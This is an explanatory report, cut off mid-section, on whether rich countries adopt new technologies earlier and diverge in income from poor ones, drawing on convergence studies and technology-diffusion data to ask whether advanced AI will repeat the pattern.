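# Do rich countries always get new technology first and pull ahead, and will advanced AI follow the same pattern?

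## The claim and the terms it needs

Two centuries ago, average incomes differed far less between countries than they do now. During the nineteenth century, the countries that industrialised first, Britain and then much of Western Europe and North America, grew much richer than the rest. Historians call this split the Great Divergence. Steam engines, railways and mechanised factories spread first in those same countries. Many people infer from this a general rule that rich countries get each important technology early, grow richer by using it, and are then well placed to get the next one early too. By that rule, today's rich countries will gain first and most from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

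*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the United Nations Development Programme, likens AI to the steam engine and warns that it could again widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless governments intervene. The World Bank is more hopeful. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in the foreword to the *World Development Report 2026* that AI offers developing economies "a lifeline they should grasp before it slips away".

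People usually state the rule and the prediction in one breath, but there are four claims in it:

1. Rich countries have pulled further ahead of poor ones in income.
2. They have had new technologies earlier.
3. Having them earlier is a cause of their pulling ahead.
4. The same will hold for advanced AI.

This report calls these the income claim, the timing claim, the causal claim and the forecast. Some can be true while others are false. If poor countries received every technology thirty years late but still grew faster than rich ones, the timing claim would be true and the income claim false. If rich countries pulled ahead because they had better schools and courts, and bought new machines early because they could afford them, the income and timing claims would be true but the causal claim false. The forecast could fail even if the other three claims were true, because AI might spread differently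 from steam or electricity. It could also come true if the historical claims were false, since AI might be the first technology to follow the pattern.

UNDP's press release *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) describes much of the last half-century as an "era of convergence", in which many lower-income countries caught up. UNDP therefore rejects the income claim for recent decades but fears the forecast, because it expects AI to reverse that convergence. The World Bank accepts that the first Industrial Revolution left poor countries far behind, but denies that AI has to do the same.

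### Ratios and gaps

"Pulled further ahead" can refer to a ratio of incomes or to a gap in dollars, and the two can move in opposite directions. If average annual income rises over a generation from $40,000 to $60,000 in a rich country and from $4,000 to $8,000 in a poor one, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5, but the gap grows from $36,000 to $52,000. The poor country gains ground in relative terms because its income doubles while the rich country's grows by half. The gap still widens because the rich country starts with a much higher income, so its smaller percentage increase adds $20,000, compared with $4,000 in the poor country.

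If R and P are the incomes of the rich and poor countries, and r and p are their growth rates over the same period, the ratio R/P falls whenever p is greater than r. The gap R − P shrinks only when p × P is greater than r × R, which means p/r must be greater than R/P. For example, if the rich country starts with ten times the poor country's income and grows at 2 percent a year, the poor country has to grow at more than 20 percent a year for the gap in dollars to shrink.

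If both countries in the example keep up their pace, with the rich one growing by half each generation and the poor one doubling, the gap widens for six generations, to about $200,000. It then shrinks, and by the eighth generation the two countries are practically level. The gap in dollars therefore widens for most of the time that a poor country is successfully catching up, so a widening gap is weak evidence that catching up has failed.

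According to CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an economics textbook, the ratio between incomes near the top and near the bottom of the world distribution has fallen by more than half since 1950, while the dollar gap between them has grown more or less continuously. The ratio is the better measure of whether poor countries are catching up. The dollar gap matters more for buying things that cost roughly the same everywhere, such as computer chips. A university in a poor country needs about as many dollars to buy a chip as a university in a rich country does.

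Economists call it convergence when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, so that the ratio of their incomes shrinks, and divergence when the reverse happens. They call faster growth among poorer countries β-convergence, and a fall in the overall spread of incomes (strictly, in the variance of their logarithms) σ-convergence. β-convergence does not guarantee σ-convergence, as Duval, Fields and Jakubson (2016) explain. If one country stays at $10,000 while another climbs from $5,000 to $25,000, the initially poorer country has grown faster, but the ratio of the higher income to the lower has risen from 2 to 2.5. Inferring σ-convergence from β-convergence is known as Galton's fallacy, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton.

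Whether poor countries are catching up also depends on which countries they are compared with. A post on the World Bank's blog *Let's Talk Development* compares poorer countries with richer ones in general, and separately compares the average country with the United States. A poor country can gain on countries in the middle of the world income distribution while the leader pulls further ahead of them all. For AI, the comparison with the leader could matter a good deal if a few countries capture most of the income from building it.

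### What it means to have a technology

Whether rich countries get new technology first depends on what counts as having it. A single imported telephone in a palace, for example, hardly amounts to a telephone system. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore separates when a technology arrives in a country from how much the country then uses it.

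The analysis uses diffusion curves. For telephones, each curve shows the number of lines in a country divided by its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year), plotted on a logarithmic scale against time. The curves for different countries have roughly the same shape but different positions. A curve further to the right rises in the same way some years later. A lower curve means that a country has fewer lines for the size of its economy, even long after the first ones were installed.

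The sideways shift corresponds to the arrival lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a country. If somebody invents a machine in 1900 and one country starts using it in 1910 and another in 1945, their lags are 10 and 45 years, so the later country trails by 35 years. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a late start puts a country at a lasting disadvantage because new versions of each technology keep appearing, and a country that began twenty years late goes on using versions twenty years behind the newest.

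The vertical shift corresponds to intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology, relative to the size of its economy, once the technology has arrived. Suppose the country with an average income of $40,000 has 50 telephone lines per 100 people, and the country with $4,000 has 5. The poor country has a tenth of the lines per person, but both have 1.25 lines for every $100,000 of income, so their intensity is the same. If the poor country had only 2 lines per 100 people, its intensity would be 40 percent of the rich country's, and poverty alone would no longer explain the shortfall. Comin and Mestieri mention taxes, interest groups that block a technology, scarce credit, and a lack of roads for cars and trucks as possible reasons, but take no position on which matters most.

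The distinction matters because, over two centuries, poor and rich countries have converged in arrival lags but diverged in intensity of use, according to Comin and Mestieri. Someone who looks only at who gets a technology first could conclude that the problem is going away.

### Three meanings of access

In discussions of AI the usual word is "access", and it covers at least three different things.

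Access to a technology can depend on permission, because a company can decline to sell in a country and a government can forbid exports. This matters for AI because, as the World Bank points out, a small number of companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips they need and the data centres that run them. These companies can keep a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, to themselves or limit it to chosen customers. They have much less control over an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal values, because anyone with enough computing power can run it.

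Another barrier is price. A service may be open to everyone, but people who have no smartphone or cannot pay for data still cannot use it. The World Bank recommends offering AI advice by voice call on basic phones for people who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone.

The last is productive use. The usual example is One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied cheap computers to schoolchildren in poor countries. The laptops arrived, but according to UNDP there were too few trained teachers, too little good local material and no reliable internet connection, and many of the laptops went unused or were misused. Economists use the word "complements" for the things a technology needs around it to be productive, such as electricity, skills, finance, data and working institutions. AI needs complements too. The World Bank describes a medical AI that doctors in Nigeria could use, but it had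 been trained on data from wealthy countries and recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted.

Statistics on AI tend to measure whether people can get it better than whether they use it productively. A count of users in a country shows that some people there are allowed to use a chatbot and can afford to, but not whether a clinic treats more patients or a firm produces more. The speed with which ChatGPT reached middle-income countries, which the World Bank stresses, is good evidence of a short arrival lag but much weaker evidence of a gain in income.

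### From earlier to richer

The causal claim is that a poor country would be richer today if it had received a technology sooner, with everything else about it unchanged. Nobody can observe this directly, and comparing countries doesn't settle it. Early adopters are richer, but that is partly because rich countries can afford to adopt early. Good schools or stable government could also lead to both early adoption and higher income.

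Because of this problem, Comin and Mestieri go beyond regressing growth on adoption. They estimate arrival lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies, allowing for the fact that richer economies demand more of everything. They then feed the estimated trends into a model of the economy and compare the incomes it implies with countries' actual incomes. The match is fairly close, which makes it plausible that differences in technology were large enough to produce much of the divergence, provided the model has the link from technology to output about right. Comin and Mestieri say they do not try to explain why poor countries used technologies less. If the reason was bad government, for example, introducing the technologies earlier might have achieved little.

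The claim is also only that early adoption was one cause, so it could be true even if colonial rule, trade and geography mattered too.

### Which AI

Two terms describe how big a thing AI might be, and the forecast means something different under each.

The more modest term is "general-purpose technology." In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg give it three features: many industries use it, it has a lot of room for improvement, and it makes research in the industries that use it more productive. Their historical examples are the steam engine and the electric motor. Electric motors replaced steam engines in factories and also prompted people to invent machines that steam could never have driven. A better light bulb has no comparable effect, so most of the gain is over once every room has one. Because so much of the benefit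 of a general-purpose technology comes from later inventions, a country can do well out of one it didn't invent. The World Bank notes that the countries that benefited most from earlier general-purpose technologies were not always the ones that invented them. Both the Bank and UNDP consider AI a general-purpose technology.

Transformative AI is a much stronger idea. It means AI that changes economic growth and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term is associated with Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that has since changed its name. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* defines it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser complains that most people take this to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business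 conferences, which is far smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those that followed the Black Death, the two world wars and the later waves of industrial technology.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold for transformative AI at productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If the historical average were 1 percent a year, productivity would double in about 70 years. It would double in about 23 years at 3 percent and about 14 years at 5 percent.

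A ten-year delay would set a country back much further if AI is transformative than if it is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Evidence from chatbots in today's shops, schools and clinics is fairly directly relevant to AI as a general-purpose technology. Applying it to transformative AI requires a further argument, because the only industrial transition of that size happened two centuries ago, without the internet to spread it.

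## What national income records show since 1800

Rich countries pulled far ahead of poor ones between about 1800 and 1990, so there was a widening gap for technology to explain. The trend since 1990 is less clear. In 2021 two groups of economists reported that poor countries had begun to catch up, but in January 2026 one of those groups published an essay called *We Were Wrong About Convergence*.

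### The long divergence

In 1776, when Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*, average income in the world's richest country (probably the Netherlands) was about four times that in the poorest countries, according to Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence*. Figures this old are partly guesswork. Economists have reconstructed incomes for today's rich countries back to about 1870, but for many poor countries there is almost no data until well into the twentieth century.

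To work around missing records, Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimated the lowest income per person a country could have had in 1870. He settled on $250 a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. The adjustment is large because haircuts, rent and other things that can't be shipped abroad cost much less in poor countries. By Pritchett's rough estimate, an income of $70 at market exchange rates becomes $250 after the adjustment.

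Pritchett had several reasons for thinking that no country could have had an average income below $250 a year. The lowest five-year average in the data was Ethiopia's $275 in the early 1960s, and the only annual figure below $250 was Uganda's $220 in 1981, during a civil war. People living on $250 a year would also have eaten about 1,600 calories a day, a level recorded almost only during famines and other catastrophes. Pritchett estimated that 765 of every 1,000 small children would have died at this income. A population shrinks when that figure is above about 600, but populations in the late nineteenth century were growing.

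Pritchett (1996) gave Ethiopia as an example of a country that must have grown more slowly than the United States between 1870 and 1960. Average income in the United States rose about four and a half times in that period. If Ethiopia had kept pace, its 1960 income of $257 would imply an income of less than $60 in 1870, which is too little for anyone to survive on. The same reasoning applies to any country with an income below $1,000 in 1960, because $1,000 is only four times the minimum needed to survive. Of the 125 countries with data, 42 were below that line.

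| 1985 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power | 1870 | 1960 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,063 | $9,895 | $18,054 |
| Poorest country | $250 (assumed) | $257 (Ethiopia) | $399 (Chad) |
| Ratio of the two, as Pritchett gives it | 8.7 | 38.5 | 45.2 |
| Average of 17 rich countries divided by average of all others | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The ratio for 1870 looks slightly off, since $2,063 divided by $250 is 8.3. Also, Australia was the richest country that year, at $3,192, rather than the United States, so the ratio of richest to poorest was up to 12.8. Neither point changes the result much. If the poorest country in 1870 had more than $250, the ratio was smaller then and has grown by more since. Even if the poorest country had only half of Pritchett's $250 floor, the ratio between the United States and that country would have been about 16 in 1870, far below the 38.5 of 1960.

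The ratio between the richest and poorest countries could still mislead, because it ignores every country in between. The last row of the table compares the averages for rich and poor countries, so it is a better guide to the world as a whole, although the 1870 average for poor countries is Pritchett's own back-projection. That ratio rose much less, from 2.4 to 4.5. Both ratios grew mostly before 1960. The gap in dollars between the average country and the United States also grew, from $1,286 in 1870 to $12,662 in 1990.

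Pritchett also checked his result against figures that the economic historian Angus Maddison had assembled for 56 countries. Between 1870 and 1960, 17 rich countries grew by 1.5 percent a year on average and 28 poorer ones by 1.2 percent. That difference is small, but it compounded over 90 years. India grew by only 0.31 percent a year and China by 0.58 percent. Maddison had little data on the very poorest countries, so his figures probably understate the divergence.

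The floor also helps in comparing particular countries, such as Britain and Mali, whose average incomes now differ by about 25 to 1. The ratio in 1800 is sometimes given as about 5 to 1, but nobody recorded incomes then in what is now Mali, so that figure relies on a proxy. In 1870, Britain's average income was $2,740, or eleven times the floor. Mali's could not have been below the floor, so the ratio was at most 11 to 1 and has at least roughly doubled since.

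### Why some economists saw convergence instead

In 1986, by contrast, the American economist William Baumol found that among sixteen industrial countries, those that were less productive in 1870 had grown faster since then, so that most of the difference between them disappeared. Maddison's figures for the 17 rich countries show the same pattern. Of the six poorest in 1870, five were among the six that grew fastest over the next 90 years, and the five richest grew slowest.

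Bradford DeLong, another American economist, pointed out in 1988 that the choice of countries had guaranteed this result. Baumol's countries were all rich by the time he studied them. Those that were already rich in 1870 had grown at an ordinary pace, but those that were poor in 1870 must have grown fast to become rich. The sample left out countries that started poor and grew slowly, as well as countries that started rich and fell behind, because they were not rich when he chose it. Anyone who picks countries this way will find that the initially poorer ones grew faster, even if growth rates are unrelated to starting income.

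The finance website Today in the Markets repeats a comparison by the economist Debraj Ray. It would be easy to find "convergence to superstardom" among the members of a top basketball team, whose backgrounds may have differed widely, because only players who became stars made the team. It would be a mistake to infer that a child picked at random will become a star too.

The remedy is to choose countries by their income at the start of the period. DeLong chose countries that were about as rich in 1870 as Baumol's. This added Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, among others, and removed Japan, which had been too poor. Most of the convergence then vanished. Pritchett's study largely avoids the problem because it includes poor countries as well as rich ones. A little bias remains because countries that collapse often stop producing statistics and drop out of the data, so the true divergence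 may have been larger than he found.

DeLong's reply does not rule out individual countries moving from one group to the other, and several have. Japan is the clearest example. In 1870 its income was $622, less than a quarter of Britain's. Its income grew slightly faster than that of the other industrial countries until 1960, and then by more than 6 percent a year for two decades. South Korea grew by 6.9 percent a year between 1960 and 1992, and Taiwan grew almost as fast. A country that started at Pritchett's floor in 1870 would have needed to grow by 4.2 percent a year to catch up with the United States by 1960. Between 1960 and 1990, 11 of 108 developing countries grew faster than that.

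Other countries fell behind. Argentina was relatively rich in the nineteenth century but, in Pritchett's account, became relatively poor. Dowrick and DeLong note that Argentina, colonial Ghana and Soviet Russia seemed to be catching up with the industrial countries between the two world wars, but call such cases exceptions. Sixteen developing countries had lower incomes in 1990 than in 1960. One was Guyana, which has since found oil and is now among the few countries in South and Central America gaining on the United States, according to Apricitas' *Low-Income Countries are Falling Behind*.

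Since 1800, some rich countries have lost their lead and some poor countries have caught up. But too few caught up to stop the average gap between rich and poor countries from growing until about 1990.

### The turn in the 1990s

Economists usually test for convergence with a simple regression. They plot each country as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the logarithm of its average income in some starting year, and the vertical axis shows how fast it grew each year, on average, over the next ten years. Then they fit a straight line:

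growth = a + b × log(starting income)

If b is negative, the line slopes downwards, meaning that poorer countries grew faster (β-convergence). If b is positive, incomes diverged. The test is "unconditional" when the equation contains only starting income. A "conditional" test also includes factors such as schooling and investment, so it measures whether poor countries grow faster than rich ones that are similar in those respects.

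In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) ran the unconditional test on successive ten-year periods, beginning in 1960. They found neither convergence nor divergence at first, then a trend towards divergence in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Incomes diverged at 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged at 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015.

Suppose one country has a tenth of another's income. On the 1985–1995 line, the poorer country would grow about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the richer one, and over the decade the richer country's income would rise from 10 times the poorer's to about 11 times. On the 2005–2015 line, the poorer country would grow about 1.6 points a year faster, and the multiple would fall to about 8.5.

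The change came from both slower growth in the richest countries and faster growth in the rest. The richest quarter grew fastest of any group in the 1980s but slowest afterwards. Their growth held steady in the 1990s and then fell from 2000, while growth in the other three quarters sped up through the 1990s and early 2000s. No one region was responsible for the trend, which is stronger when sub-Saharan Africa is excluded.

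Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, reached much the same conclusion using three different sets of income data. They too found that growth had slowed in rich countries, by about half a percentage point on average, but they gave more weight to the improvement in poorer ones. Average growth rose by a little under one point in low-income countries and by about one and a half points in middle-income ones. Much of the improvement came about because fewer countries had disastrous growth. Average growth was negative in 42 percent of low-income countries in the 1980s, compared with 16 percent in the 2010s.

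In an earlier post for the Center for Global Development, Patel and his co-authors made the same point without a regression. Of the 43 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65 percent had since grown faster than the average rich country, as had 82 percent of 62 middle-income countries.

Developing countries caught up very slowly, however. Patel and colleagues estimated that at the pace of 2000–2019, an average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its income and its long-run level. The gap is measured in logarithms, so closing half of it would reduce a ratio of 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Over the 19 years they measured, the same pace would reduce a ratio of 10 to 1 to about 8.4 to 1. In studies that adjust for differences in schooling and similar factors, half the gap closes in about 35 years.

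Patel and his co-authors found no meaningful fall in the overall spread of incomes across countries (σ-convergence), even well into the period when poorer countries were growing faster than richer ones. Middle-income countries grew fastest, ahead of the poorest.

Kremer and colleagues investigated why unconditional convergence had appeared. Conditional convergence already existed in the 1960s, meaning that poor countries tended to grow faster than rich ones that were otherwise similar. Over time, countries became more alike, as poor ones moved towards rich ones in schooling, government policy and cultural attitudes. The remaining differences also came to matter less for growth. In 1985, a political rights score one standard deviation higher predicted 0.6 percentage points more growth a year over the next decade. By 2005, it predicted almost no extra growth.

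One possible explanation is that terrible institutions hold a country back but mediocre ones don't, and fewer countries now have terrible ones. Another is that the earlier link between political rights and growth was partly a fluke of the data. Kremer and his co-authors mention a faster spread of technology as another possible cause of convergence, but did not set out to test it.

### The doubts and the retraction

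Some economists disagree that anything fundamental has changed. Paul Johnson and Chris Papageorgiou used the same kind of data and found little sign that poor countries were catching up. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Johnson says that poor countries, "unless something changes, are destined to stay poor". According to Kremer and his co-authors, the results differ partly because Johnson and Papageorgiou always measured growth from 1960, so their figures include the decades when poor countries did badly as well as the one when they did well.

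Growth in low-income countries fell in every decade from the 1960s to the 1990s and was negative in the 1980s and 1990s, according to VoxEU's *It’s too soon for optimism about convergence*. It then revived suddenly in the 2000s, but one good decade could have been the start of a lasting recovery or just luck.

According to Hoffman's *Is GDP a Kind of Factory?*, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian concluded in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026) that the trend had reversed and poor countries were falling behind again. In 2021, the same three had written that growth was "now unambiguously characterized by unconditional convergence". They may still have read the earlier data correctly, since poorer countries could have grown faster for about two decades and then stopped. Their mistake was to call that period a new era.

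The writer David Oks attributes the whole episode to China. According to Hoffman, China's building boom created enormous demand for copper, iron, soybeans and oil, and incomes surged in the poor countries that sold them. When Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s, growth in those countries collapsed. Oks and Williams had made a similar case in the policy journal American Affairs, adding that the boom locked many countries into exporting raw materials and that East Asian industry displaced factories elsewhere.

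The decade in which Kremer and his co-authors found convergence, 2005 to 2015, coincides almost exactly with the commodity boom. But they had already considered this explanation, and they still found the trend after removing countries rich in natural resources. Patel and his co-authors had likewise excluded oil producers in 2021. So the boom can't have worked only through resource producers. It could have helped other countries indirectly, for instance if a copper exporter bought more from its neighbours, and neither test rules that out.

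Hoffman's own complaint is that GDP can rise without a country becoming better able to produce things. A country that sells its copper at a high price has a higher GDP while the price lasts, but it may end up with no more factories, power lines or skilled workers than it had before. On that view, even real convergence in income could happen without poor countries gaining that ability.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (November 2026) accepts that the gap between rich and poor countries was apparently closing in the first two decades of this century. But it argues that many poor countries now have no clear way to industrialise, and that joining the world economy no longer gives them the same chance of catching up.

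Imam (2026) raises a different doubt in *Convergence from Above*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. When the ratio of rich to poor incomes falls, the usual regression cannot show whether poor countries sped up or rich ones stalled. Japan's growth, for example, slowed sharply after the early 1990s and never recovered, which brought other countries closer to it without making them any richer.

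Imam compared each country's actual income with the income one would expect from its investment, population growth and schooling. Countries above their expected level later grew more slowly. When the gap between actual and expected income was one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between countries), growth was about 2 percentage points a year lower over the next five years. Among countries in the top income group, 21 percent of those above their expected level dropped to the next group within five years, compared with 8 percent of those below it.

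Imam estimates that this falling back from above made up about a third of the convergence his method could explain between 1960 and 2019. The share was smaller after 1990, when large emerging economies were growing fast. So slower growth at the top was probably a minor part of the convergence reported in 2021, as Patel and his co-authors said at the time.

The one-third figure is rough. Imam cannot observe the income that a country "ought" to have, so he has to estimate it, and a country that looks too rich for its investment and schooling may have an important advantage he did not measure, such as good government. Over ten years instead of five, the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Poor countries can also be above their expected level, so the third does not come only from rich countries.

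### Countries, people and dollars

All these regressions weight countries equally, so a country of two million people influences the fitted line as much as China does. This makes sense for testing whether poor countries generally grow faster than rich ones, because each country is one test of the rule. It makes less sense for measuring how the world's poor have fared, since more than a third of the world's people live in China and India.

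Incomes in the last few decades appear to have converged much more when countries are weighted by population. China and India have so many people and grew so fast that they began to reduce global inequality, according to a column in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In 1950 average income in the United States was 17 times India's. The ratio rose to nearly 30 by 1990, then fell to 9 by 2017. China has come further still, with its average income rising from 29.2 to 33.5 percent of the American level between 2021 and 2026, according to Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*.

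Convergence looks weaker again when the two countries are left out. Oks and Williams argue that East Asia's success has statistically "compensated" for stagnation almost everywhere else. Their argument is strongest when countries are weighted by population, because China alone can then outweigh dozens of small countries. But Asia matters even when every country counts equally. In their 2021 regressions, Patel and his co-authors found significantly weaker convergence when they dropped Asian countries and much stronger convergence when they dropped sub-Saharan Africa instead.

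Of the 43 countries that were poor in 1990, 28 (65 percent) grew faster than the average rich country, and many of those must be outside Asia. But a country can outgrow the average rich country and still grow more slowly than the United States, which has grown faster than many other rich countries.

Whether the gap between rich and poor countries is widening also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in dollars. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan claim that the gap between the rich "global North" and the poorer "global South" is widening. If they mean the gap in dollars, the claim is true even for India, whose average income grew much faster than America's. In 1990 India's average income was about a thirtieth of America's, so the gap was 97 percent of American income. By 2017 India's was a ninth of America's, and the gap was 89 percent of a much larger American income. The dollar gap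 would have shrunk only if American incomes had risen by less than 9 percent in those 27 years, and they rose by far more.

The claim is false about income ratios for India and China, and therefore for a large share of the people in the global South. It is much more plausible for other regions. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, finds that most countries in South and Central America are falling further behind the United States in relative terms, and that most African countries are failing to catch up, with Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as the main exceptions.

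## When countries adopted new technologies and how much they used them

For most of the period in which incomes diverged, rich countries got most new technologies first, often by decades. The delay has shrunk to a few years for recent inventions, but poorer countries have fallen further behind in how much they use a technology once they have it.

### From counting adopters to counting machines

In a classic early study from 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches looked at the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in several American states. The share rose over time in an S-shaped curve. A few farmers tried the seed at first, then most switched, and then the curve flattened because hardly anyone was left to switch.

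Later researchers drew the same kind of curve for many other technologies, but the share of adopters can mislead. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that a company counts as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do. They mention cotton mills around 1910, where productivity differed between countries mostly because of how intensively the mills used spindles and looms.

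Counting adopters requires surveys of individual farms or firms, which are hard to assemble, so Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and colleagues collected national totals in a dataset called CHAT. It covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over 200 years. For credit and debit cards, CHAT has the number of card payments per person, which rises when more people get a card or when cardholders use their cards more often. For telephones and computers, it has the number of machines, and for a method of making steel, it has the tonnes a country makes that way.

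Totals like these often don't follow an S-curve. Comin and his colleagues tried to fit one to 3,921 combinations of a country and a technology, and it didn't fit 53 percent of them. In many of those cases, the measure had no fixed ceiling. Card payments per person, for example, can keep rising, unlike the share of farmers who plant hybrid corn, which can't exceed 100 percent.

The simplest way to use such data is to count how many years earlier the United States reached another country's level of use. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so it was 41 years behind. In 2002 Spain had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, which put it 13 years behind. Countries that are far behind in one technology tend to be far behind in others, and in income too.

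This "usage lag" combines several effects. Uruguay could have been 41 years behind because electricity arrived late, because Uruguayans used little of it once it arrived, or because they were poorer than Americans and bought less of everything. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured the delay in arrival separately, estimating that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after invention. Comin and Mestieri later extended the method to also measure how much countries used each technology.

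### Reading a telephone curve

For telephones, and other technologies that CHAT counts in machines, Comin and Mestieri's formula is roughly

log(lines ÷ GDP) = level + trend + b × [0.3 × log(years since arrival) − 0.7 × log(GDP per person)]

The last term accounts for higher wages in rich countries, which make any service more expensive to run. The number b measures how strongly demand responds to cost, and is about 3.6 using Comin and Mestieri's average estimate. Multiplying b by 0.3 gives about 1, so, leaving trend and income aside, the number of lines relative to GDP grows roughly in proportion to the years since telephones arrived. In percentage terms, this growth is fast at first and then slows.

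Even without early records, the growth in a technology's use can show that one country adopted it long before another. The telephone was invented in 1876. Among the 54 countries with usable estimates, a fast adopter (at the tenth percentile) had a lag of 4 years and a slow one (at the ninetieth) had a lag of 92, so telephones would have arrived in 1880 and 1968. Between 1978 and 1988, the late country would go from its tenth year with telephones to its twentieth, and its lines relative to GDP would roughly double. The early country would go from its 98th year to its 108th, and its lines relative to GDP would grow by about a tenth.

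Comin and Mestieri first fit the curve to the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, to find the trend and b. They held those fixed and then found the arrival date and level that best fit each country's data. The method fails if the data start so late that the curve has already straightened. They discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that put a technology's arrival well before its invention, which left 1,189 of the original 1,841 combinations.

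Once both countries have had telephones for long enough, the arrival date stops mattering and the curves run parallel. The vertical gap that remains after allowing for income comes from the difference in intensity. Comin and Mestieri divide this gap by b to express it as a kind of efficiency. On this measure, the average country is at 34 percent of the Western level for telephones, which means it used as few as one would expect if they had been only a third as productive there as in the West. The shortfall in the number of telephones is larger because, with b at 3.6, a 1 percent fall in intensity reduces the number of lines by about 3.6 percent, other things being equal.

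### Shorter delays, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. "Western" here means the 17 countries Angus Maddison put in that group, including Japan.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Fast and slow adopters (years) | Average intensity (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58 and 171 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21 and 180 | 75 |
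| Railways (passengers) | 1825 | 73 | 26 and 120 | 63 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 4 and 92 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 and 71 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 and 65 | 27 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 24 and 69 | 30 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 and 17 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 and 19 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 and 9 | 47 |
| All 25 | | 42 | 8 and 82 | 47 |

The average lag of 42 years includes rich countries, which also had to wait for most inventions. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) therefore looks at the gap between fast and slow adopters, which is about 6 years for personal computers and the internet and about 8 years for mobile phones.

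Adoption lags fell everywhere, but faster outside the West. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted lines, an invention from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach a non-Western one, a gap of 42 years. An invention from 1983 took about 11 and 14 years, a gap of 3. Some of this decline could be an illusion, because no country could yet have waited 80 years for an invention from 1983. That probably matters little for mobile phones and the internet, which reached almost every country fairly quickly.

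By contrast, the gap between Western and non-Western countries in how intensively they used new technologies widened. For technologies invented in 1820, the fitted line puts non-Western use at 55 percent of the Western level. That figure falls by half a percent with each later year of invention, to about 24 percent for technologies invented in 1983.

Comin and Mestieri describe 47 percent as the average for non-Western countries, but it seems to cover all 1,189 combinations, including 306 from Western countries, whose average is 100 percent by definition. Without those 306, the average would be about 36 percent.

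The decline in intensity is also much less regular than the decline in lags. Outside the West, the year of invention accounts for 41 percent of the variation in lags but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity. The five technologies with the lowest intensity are combine harvesters, cars, tractors, trucks and telephones, all invented between 1876 and 1912. Computers, mobile phones and the internet all have higher intensity than these. Comin and Mestieri consider whether intensity dropped once, around 1860, and then stayed low, which would give less reason to expect poor countries to use the next technology even less than the last one. They find that a steady decline fits better, though not closely.

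In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, extended the data to more recent inventions. They added three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), electric cars, and solar and wind power. Across all 31 technologies, the average lag is 41 years and the average intensity is 53 percent, almost the same as the earlier averages. For developing economies alone, the average intensity is 44 percent.

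Mobile networks are an exception to the usual pattern. Developing countries' average intensity of use is 110 percent of the level in advanced countries for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. Fink and colleagues take this as compelling evidence of leapfrogging, in which developing countries went straight to mobile networks without building many fixed lines. They also conclude that the gap in intensity may be closing for digital technologies in general.

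The data don't support a conclusion that strong. The new figures for 2G, 3G and 4G count the people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Once networks reach nearly everyone, rich countries can't stay ahead on this measure, however much more they use their phones. In the same study, average intensity is still only 43 percent for mobile phones, 44 percent for the internet and 50 percent for personal computers. The samples are also small, since the estimate of rising intensity for inventions after 1990 is based on 83 combinations from developing economies, and the 2G figure on 23 of the 110 countries with data.

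Fink and colleagues also found that the country alone explains 28 percent of the variation in lags, while the technology alone explains 58 percent. So some countries do tend to adopt technologies earlier than others, but a slow country can easily get a fast-spreading technology sooner after its invention than a fast country gets a slow-spreading one.

### Eighty, forty and twenty years

The World Bank writes that AI is spreading much faster than steam power, electricity and the internet did. It says steam took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20.

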